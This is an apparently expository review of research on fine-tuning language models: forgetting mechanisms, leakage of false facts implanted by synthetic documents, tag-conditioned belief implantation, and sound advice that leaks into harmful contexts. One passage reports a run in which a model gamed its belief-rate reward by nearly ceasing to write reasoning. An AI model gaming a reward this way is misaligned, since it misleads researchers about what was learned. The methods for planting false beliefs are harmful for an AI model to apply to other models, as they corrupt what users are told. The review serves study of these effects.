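One possible explanation is that much of the similarity comes from a component that all these vectors share. Through this component, each new fact would push every old city towards the new fact's answer. Because the invented places were spread evenly over the countries, most of these pushes would cancel, leaving mainly the effects of more specific similarities. If the new answers were all of one kind, the pushes would add up.

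The derivation also assumes that training leaves the keys unchanged, which was only roughly true. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far training moved the middle-layer vectors of real places, using one minus the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after. With both the codes and the blends, the distance first rose to about 0.05, apparently because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed there with the codes but rose to about 0.11 with the blends.

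### Keeping the old answers in place

To protect old facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass through the data, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy. They then continued training on the full mixture, penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The table compares this with methods that limit changes to the weights. Where a method had adjustable settings, they report the best one.

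| Training method | Old facts (%) | New facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Shrinking all weights slightly at each step | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty for moving away from the saved weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Stronger penalty on weights important for known facts | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |

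Training only attention protected the old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones. This method is useful for teaching a format or style. With self-distillation, the model kept most of the old facts and still learned nearly all the new ones.

Limits on weight changes help less because they apply regardless of which old facts overlap with the new ones. The output penalty acts directly on the scores where the interference appears. It worked about as well when Kaplan and colleagues applied it only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The penalty also kept the movement of the old places' internal vectors to about 0.05, the same as with the random codes. This result is consistent with interference through similar subjects, but a penalty on outputs should also resist a general shift towards new answers.

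Both remedies also worked on ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 examples, accuracy on facts the model had known was 7.4 points below its peak with standard fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so the difference between the two remedies is about two questions.

### Old facts that disappear and come back

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (October 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues found a kind of forgetting that partly reverses itself. They pretrained a small transformer on biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people. For each attribute, such as employer or birthplace, they split the possible answers in half and assigned one half to each group. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half.

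Recall of facts about the second group barely changed at first. Recall for the first group collapsed to 12%, then partly returned even though training continued on the new people alone, so the facts that returned must still have been in the weights. It later declined slowly. At the lowest point, the right answer still ranked first among the answers from its own half for 86% of the first group's facts, but the model had mostly stopped choosing from that half. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly for both groups, without a collapse.

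Palit and colleagues reproduced these phases in a two-layer memory where every key is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to one fact. A training step on a new fact moves the vector of every old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The specific parts barely overlap, so for every pair the overlap is close to a constant α, the strength of the shared part. Averaged over the new facts, each old vector therefore moves by about

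−α × (mean error of the new facts)

where the error is the gradient of the loss with respect to a new fact's vector. Early in fine-tuning, the model spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves, while all the right answers are in one. The errors therefore have a large part in common, which pushes every vector towards that half. If the right answers come from both halves, most of this common push cancels.

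The common push also acts much faster than the model learns individual facts. In the small memory, which had 128 new facts and α = 0.5, a fact's own error entered its vector with a weight of 1/128, while the average error entered every vector with a weight of 1/2. This is why the old facts collapsed well before the model had learned all the new ones.

The recovery comes from normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each vector to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a vector specific to one fact has length 3, and training adds a shared part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is now 5, so rescaling the vector to length 1 leaves the specific part with length 0.6, compared with 1 if there were no shared part. This shrinking helps at first, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, shrinking them does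 harm, so training starts to remove the shared part, and the old facts become readable again. When the researchers removed normalisation from the small memory, the old facts collapsed and never returned.

For each attribute in the transformer, Palit and colleagues computed the average change in the scores over all the old facts and subtracted it from each fact's scores. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline, which is evidence that the shift caused the collapse here too. The timing also matched. Across different learning rates and batch sizes, the lowest point came between steps 34 and 100, but always when the model had learned 36–44% of the new facts. With fewer new people, it came later in the learning of their facts, as in the small memory.

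### The same collapse in a pretrained model

Because the transformer's data had been designed to produce this effect, Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model, on 422 facts from CounterFact. It recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned it on facts about either invented people, with randomly assigned employers, cities, citizenships and languages, or real but little-known products and their manufacturers. They then took the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix in the transformer layers and removed the single direction that accounted for the largest share of it.

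| New facts | Training step | Old facts, as trained (%) | Old facts, direction removed (%) | New facts, as trained (%) | New facts, direction removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The original removal also made the model lose some new facts, so it might just have undone part of the training. But for the real products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts when it knew 34% of the new ones, while the model in ordinary training recalled only 73% of the old facts when it had learned as many new ones.

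When the new facts were about invented people, the model recovered some of the old facts during training, as the small transformer had. When they were about real products, its recall of the old facts kept declining, even after it had learned all the new ones. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name hints at what kind of company made it, so the shared direction would remain useful for predicting the new answers and training would not push the model to remove it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

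### Telling the two kinds of damage apart

A shared shift and interference from a similar subject can produce the same wrong answer, so you can't tell the cause from a single answer. Suppose a model knows the countries of ten cities, and each right country starts 3 ahead of "Greece". A shared shift might raise "Greece" by 4 for all ten. Learning about Bergadena, with the push of 6 from the earlier example, would affect the cities unequally if Bergadena's key overlaps by 0.8 with Milan's and by 0.1 with each of the others. The table shows how much "Greece" gains on the right country. The model answers wrongly if the gain exceeds 3.

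| Cause | Milan | Each of the other nine cities |
|---|---|---|
| Shared shift | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Shared shift, after subtracting the average gain | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Similar key | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Similar key, after subtracting the average gain | 3.8 | −0.4 |

The shared shift makes all ten answers wrong, and subtracting the average gain corrects them all. The similar key makes only the Milan answer wrong, and subtracting the average gain, about 1 in this case, doesn't correct it.

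The slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiments is the second kind of damage. In their small memory, wrong answers about old facts in the first group were about twice as likely to match the new fact with the most similar key as a random new fact. This is the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe, and the shared shift adds to it early in training.

The shared shift reaches the old facts mostly through a component that all the keys share. It looks like what the output-level explanation predicts, because the model gives answers of the newly taught kind whatever the subject, but a smaller part of the bias lies in the output layer itself. When Palit and colleagues froze that layer in the small memory, the recovered accuracy rose only from 56% to 61%.

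Priming with "vermilion" may be a shift shared only by prompts on one theme. The model learned a single odd text, so no other new answers could offset its effect, which was strongest on prompts about colours. Undoing the largest weight changes also resembles removing the main direction of an update, since both reduced the unwanted spread while keeping at least part of what the model had learned, but the largest individual changes need not all belong to one direction. Researchers could test for a shared shift by subtracting the average change in scores over many colour prompts and checking whether the model's old colour answers return.

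Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, propose a different mechanism, which involves attention. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about four attributes of invented people. When all the training facts about one attribute, such as university, were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Including some known facts of the same kind reduced this loss. As the model's accuracy fell, so did its attention to the person's name. The damage spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training questions, not to those with a similar meaning.

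The link with attention is a correlation, and it fits poorly with Palit and colleagues' transformer. There, the weights that determine where attention goes accounted for only 11% of the shared shift, while those that determine what attention writes accounted for 84%. The other findings fit the shared shift well. If a question's wording forms part of its key, questions that share words will also share a shift. Known facts of the same kind would oppose that shift, because their answers act in the opposite direction.

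That would also help explain why mixing old material into training works. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that a model can generate approximate replay text itself. Results from Palit and colleagues' small memory suggest that replaying only a few old facts has limits. When they included 16 of the 128 old facts in training, the lowest accuracy on the others rose from 17% to 50%, but final accuracy on them rose only from 54% to 62% because the slow interference between individual facts continued.

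## Facts and advice meant for one context: when they stay there and when they leak

If one odd text can make a model mention vermilion in unrelated answers, we might expect the tens of thousands of documents used in synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to make it mention their story even more. In an appendix to *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues measured how often this happens and tested what prevents it. Later studies tried to tie a taught fact to a tag in the prompt, and found that good advice can leak from one context to another as facts can.

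### A drug that comes up unasked

One of the implanted stories was about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In the synthetic documents, the drug did well in trials and a committee of the US drug regulator, the FDA, backed it unanimously. In reality the approval was controversial, and the drug later left the market. Slocum and colleagues then asked three kinds of question:

- closely related ones, such as how the FDA evaluates drugs for rare neurological diseases
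- distantly related ones, such as what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy
- unrelated ones with words that might set the model off, such as a request for help with a novel that includes committee votes.

All three answers in the published examples mention Relyvrio. In the novel, a doctor whose sister died of ALS reviews the drug's trial results.

The researchers counted any mention of the story, whether or not it agreed with the false version. Models trained only on synthetic documents mentioned it much more often than the original model did. Mixing in web pages reduced the mentions, and tagging the start of each synthetic document reduced them further, especially on distant questions. Even with both changes, the models mentioned the story somewhat more often than the original model did.

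The tag works because many of the documents state the false fact near the beginning. Without a tag, a model predicts these documents better if it raises the probability of the fact at the start of any text. With a tag, it can make that increase depend on the tag. The training loss excludes the tag, so the model doesn't learn to write it. The tag affects only whether the models bring up the fact unasked. The belief doesn't depend on the tag, since the models still gave the false version when asked about it directly with no tag in the prompt.

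Slocum and colleagues also told models that they had recently been trained on something false and asked what it was. Some models named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. They were probably naming a subject that training had made prominent, rather than something they represented as false.

### Traces on unrelated web pages

Training can leave traces of its subject inside a model even when the model's answers don't mention it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for these traces while the model processed text unrelated to the training.

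1. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 web texts and record the residual stream in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
2. They subtract the original model's vector from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts, which gives one difference vector for each position.
3. They translate each difference vector into words, either with the logit lens or by pasting it into a prompt that makes the model name the word the vector most resembles.
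4. They add a scaled copy of the vector to the fine-tuned model's residual stream while it answers ordinary requests.

For a small Gemma model taught the story about baking cakes at 450°F, the top words included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

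The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the others had learned behaviors such as giving bad medical advice or playing a word-guessing game. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training. The researchers gave these results to GPT-5 and let it put five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but not the results.

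To find out what the difference vector does, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity along this direction with the corresponding part from the original model. The fine-tuned model then predicted the synthetic documents less well. In Qwen and Llama, it also predicted ordinary web text better. In Gemma, training had changed the internal vectors too much for a clear result. The researchers conclude that the vector is a form of overfitting. All the training documents share a subject, so a model predicts them better if it represents that subject all the time.

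This resembles the nearly constant vector that LoRA adapters added in the experiments with codenamed cities, and it combines the two explanations of spread. Later layers can use the vector's meaning, as the shared-representation explanation requires. But the model adds the vector whatever the text is about, which makes one subject more likely everywhere, as the output-level explanation predicts.

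Mixing in unrelated text reduces the traces more than it would if the model added the same vector everywhere. Suppose that a vector of length 1 is best for the synthetic documents and length 0 is best for web pages, and that the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best length. If a share p of the training texts are synthetic, the best constant length is p. One web page for every ten synthetic documents would then shorten the vector only to 0.91, but in the experiments this amount of web text reduced the traces substantially. The model probably learns to add the vector only where it helps, because this lowers the loss once training includes other subjects.

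Mixing can also weaken what the model learns. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding one web page for every ten documents removed the traces but reduced belief in the implanted facts. Broad training, such as that used to turn a model into a chat assistant, left few or no traces. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for models trained in the usual way. Many experiments on taught facts use narrowly fine-tuned models, so they may exaggerate how much facts leak.

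### One tag for any fact

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger (November 2026) tried to make a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a tag, but only while the tagged fact was in the prompt. Ordinary SDF needs a separate training run for each new fact.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents, each preceded by a prompt with that document's fact inside the tag. They trained the main model on about 1,000 facts, with up to 500 documents for each. Some of the facts were true, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat everything in the tag as false. About 6% of the training examples were conversations. These included ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, paired with the original model's answers. The researchers then put new facts in the tag to see whether the model would act on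 them.

Their belief rate is stricter than the one Slocum and colleagues used. An answer counts only if it acts on the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning cites the tag or the prompt as the source. On simple questions about new facts, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Part of this rise came from the model no longer citing the prompt. In a similar test, the original model went along with the fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt. The larger Qwen3.6-27B went along with about 90% of facts after training, but its belief rate under the strict definition never exceeded 0.2, so it had mostly learned to follow the tag openly.

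The number of different facts seems to matter more than the number of documents about each. With 40 facts, raising the number of documents per fact from one to 500 increased the belief rate only from 0.21 to 0.32. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. After training on 4,000 facts, the rate was 0.76 on these test facts and about 0.6 on false claims from two public datasets.

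Whether the belief stayed tied to the tag depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With the false fact in the tag, all three learning rates that Sutradhar and Roger tried led to the same level of belief within 64 steps. Without the tag, belief stayed at the original model's level only at the lowest rate, 6 × 10⁻⁵. At two and four times that rate, the model also asserted the false facts without the tag, which testing only with the tag would not have revealed.

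A low learning rate alone did not keep the facts from leaking. When the researchers trained on the documents without the conversations, belief without the tag reached 0.56 even at the lowest rate and 0.77 at the highest. The conversations seem to have had the same effect as the web pages in ordinary SDF, by training the model on contexts where the facts don't belong.

Training on false facts also changed models' answers about things the documents never mentioned. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. The original Qwen gave invented names, such as the Ondari River and a spice called girran, an average probability of 0.8% of being real. After ordinary SDF on a single false fact, this rose to 34.3%, averaged over 25 models. In the model trained with the tag, it was 11.6%. Scores for one group of real things, which included Eton College and the planet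 Mercury, fell slightly after ordinary SDF, from 99.4% to 98.8%. A general preference for the word "real" should have raised those scores too, so it doesn't fully explain the rise for invented names.

### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the tag. The reward was 1 if a response acted on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt anywhere, including in the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. On some tests, this raised the belief rate to the level of ordinary SDF.

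But the reward is almost the same as the definition of the belief rate. A model can earn it by no longer mentioning the tag, without treating the fact any differently, so the higher belief rate is weak evidence of deeper belief. The researchers used different questions for their main tests, but a habit of not mentioning the tag could carry over to those too. One of their failed runs shows how misleading the score can be, because the model reached a perfect belief rate of 1.0 after it had almost stopped writing reasoning.

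They therefore used the Jacobian lens to look for signs of doubt inside the model. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes it as meant to detect information that a model doesn't output but could if asked.

Unlike the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer vector as if the later layers would leave it unchanged, the Jacobian lens first estimates what they would do to it. It uses a matrix J of derivatives, which describes how a small change to the middle-layer vector changes the final-layer vector, averaged over many prompts and token positions. In the notation of *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the result for a vector h at layer l is

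softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. Suppose the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and (0, 1) is the output direction for "false". The logit lens would give the vector (1, 0) a score of zero for "false", while the Jacobian lens would give it a high score.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the lens's top ten tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28, measured just after the model had processed the fact in the tag.

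| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
| | False facts that other models learned | 0.324 |
| Trained with the tag | True | 0.010 |
| | False | 0.013 |

The model trained with the tag therefore showed almost no sign of doubt about false facts. This was before reinforcement learning, so the reward can't have caused it. The result was the same when the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model, so it's unlikely that fine-tuning had merely changed the vectors in a way the old lens couldn't read.

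However, a model can show no doubt about a statement without believing it. Every training document was written as if the fact in its tag were true, so the model may have learned not to assess tagged statements. Signs of doubt also weakened outside the tag. For untagged false statements in the system prompt, the count of these signs fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 after training. Before reinforcement learning, the count for a fact did not predict how often the model stood by it when challenged (rank correlation 0.03). After reinforcement learning, the model stood by facts with higher counts less often (−0.37).

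### Good advice in the wrong place

Good advice can also become harmful when it leaks into another context. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on advice that was sound in its own context, then tested them in contexts where it would be harmful. They call the resulting failure context confusion.

In the privacy experiment, the 1,000 training answers recommended keeping or sharing things such as research data and open-source code. One answer recommended that a wildlife survey keep its raw sound recordings. The matching test question was whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before keeping background sounds. The original Llama 3 8B answered yes. After training, the model recommended keeping the raw recordings, and one reason it gave was that background noise can reveal when people are at home.

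Two other experiments had the same design. One trained models on choosing animals for breeding by sex and tested them on gender equality among people. The other trained them on factual descriptions of danger and violence, such as boxing matches, and tested them on physical safety. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the table shows the share of answers that scored 70 or more.

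| Model | Privacy: before and after (%) | Gender equality: before and after (%) | Physical safety: before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0, 11.9 | 0.6, 34.4 | 6.9, 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2, 15.3 | 1.6, 29.2 | 6.3, 17.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.4, 31.2 | 3.0, 43.6 | 25.8, 31.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2, 28.2 | 3.4, 51.1 | 20.9, 27.2 |

These rates don't measure how often the models would go wrong on ordinary questions, because the researchers had a model write each test question as a counterpart to a training question, with similar wording, which makes confusion more likely. But the problem also appeared with Dolly, an existing public collection of instructions and answers. The researchers picked 391 examples in which the answer compares options and chooses between them, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more unfair answers about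 groups of people, such as older or disabled job applicants, than models trained on 391 random examples.

The damage was mostly confined to the matching subject. Training on research data raised the rate on gender questions by at most 2.3 points, and none of the trained models exceeded 2% on a standard test for broad misalignment. A developer could therefore easily miss the problem, and checking the training examples one by one wouldn't reveal it, because each answer is sound.

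### What rewording and extra data change

The similar wording raises the possibility that the models were only reacting to familiar words. Bakman and colleagues had another model reword the test questions in three ways while keeping their meaning:

- The first version used wording as different as possible from the original.
- The second avoided the 20 words in the questions that most increased the probability of words common to the training answers and the bad answers.
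- The third kept those words but changed the rest.

On the privacy questions, the first two versions lowered the rate of bad answers but left it well above the rate before training. With the third, the rate was generally closer to that for the original questions. So particular words contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it. All three versions kept the purpose of each question, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with quite different privacy questions.

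Adding general safety data to the training text didn't reliably help with privacy, even with 4,000 examples alongside the 1,000 training answers. But adding just 50 sound answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to its level before training. Putting sound answers to similar questions in the prompt also nearly eliminated the problem, but a general instruction to pay attention to context had mixed effects.

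Ordinary web pages succeeded in SDF probably because the leakage there is of a different kind. A vector that the model adds to every text does harm on almost any unrelated page, so training on such pages counteracts it. Advice that spreads only to similar questions does no harm on general safety examples, so training on them changes the model little. Developers therefore have to know in advance which similar questions are at risk, which is difficult.

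### From similar questions to similar shifts

Bakman and colleagues think that questions about research data and questions about private data start out with similar internal vectors, and that training shifts both in the same direction, which triggers the learned advice. They tested some parts of this explanation by intervening in the models, but they have only a correlation for one part.

To find a direction that produces the bad advice, the researchers averaged the fine-tuned model's vectors over its bad answers and over its acceptable ones, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the original model at one layer made it give bad answers more often than adding a random vector did. The directions for privacy, gender equality and physical safety were nearly at right angles to one another, so the models had not learned one general tendency to give bad advice.

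Next they measured how training had shifted the vectors at the last token of each training question. They added the average shift to the original model's vectors for the test questions, at every layer. This also produced more bad answers than adding a random vector did. They changed only the vectors for the question, not the answer, which suggests that the advice depends on how the model represents the question. These first two experiments are interventions and show that each vector is enough to produce some bad answers.

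The earlier algebra for a training step suggests that test questions should shift in the same way as the training questions if their vectors are similar. In the original model, the privacy questions' vectors were nearly as similar to the training questions' vectors as those were to one another. After real training, the privacy questions had also shifted much more like the training questions than unrelated questions had. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't show that the similarity caused the bad advice.

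To test that, the researchers made the two kinds of question less similar during training. At every layer, they subtracted a multiple of the test questions' average vector from the training questions' vectors. For example, if the test vector is (1, 0) and a training vector is (0.8, 0.6), their overlap is 0.8. Subtracting half the test vector leaves (0.3, 0.6) and reduces the overlap to 0.3. Training should then affect the test question less. The rate of bad answers fell substantially in most cases.

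This is the best evidence that similarity between the questions matters, but the models also learned the training answers somewhat less well. Their average loss on those answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, whereas ordinary training brought it down to 0.94, and weaker learning alone might have reduced the leakage a little. Bakman and colleagues compared the method only with ordinary training, so we don't know whether subtracting a random vector of the same size would have helped too. They also didn't try removing the shift from the fine-tuned model's vectors for the test questions, which would show whether the bad advice depends on it.

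Bakman and colleagues moved internal vectors away from those for another context, and the advice spread less to that context. This is nearly the reverse of the experiment with invented capitals, in which Jang and colleagues made facts easier to retrieve by moving internal vectors towards those for other forms of request.
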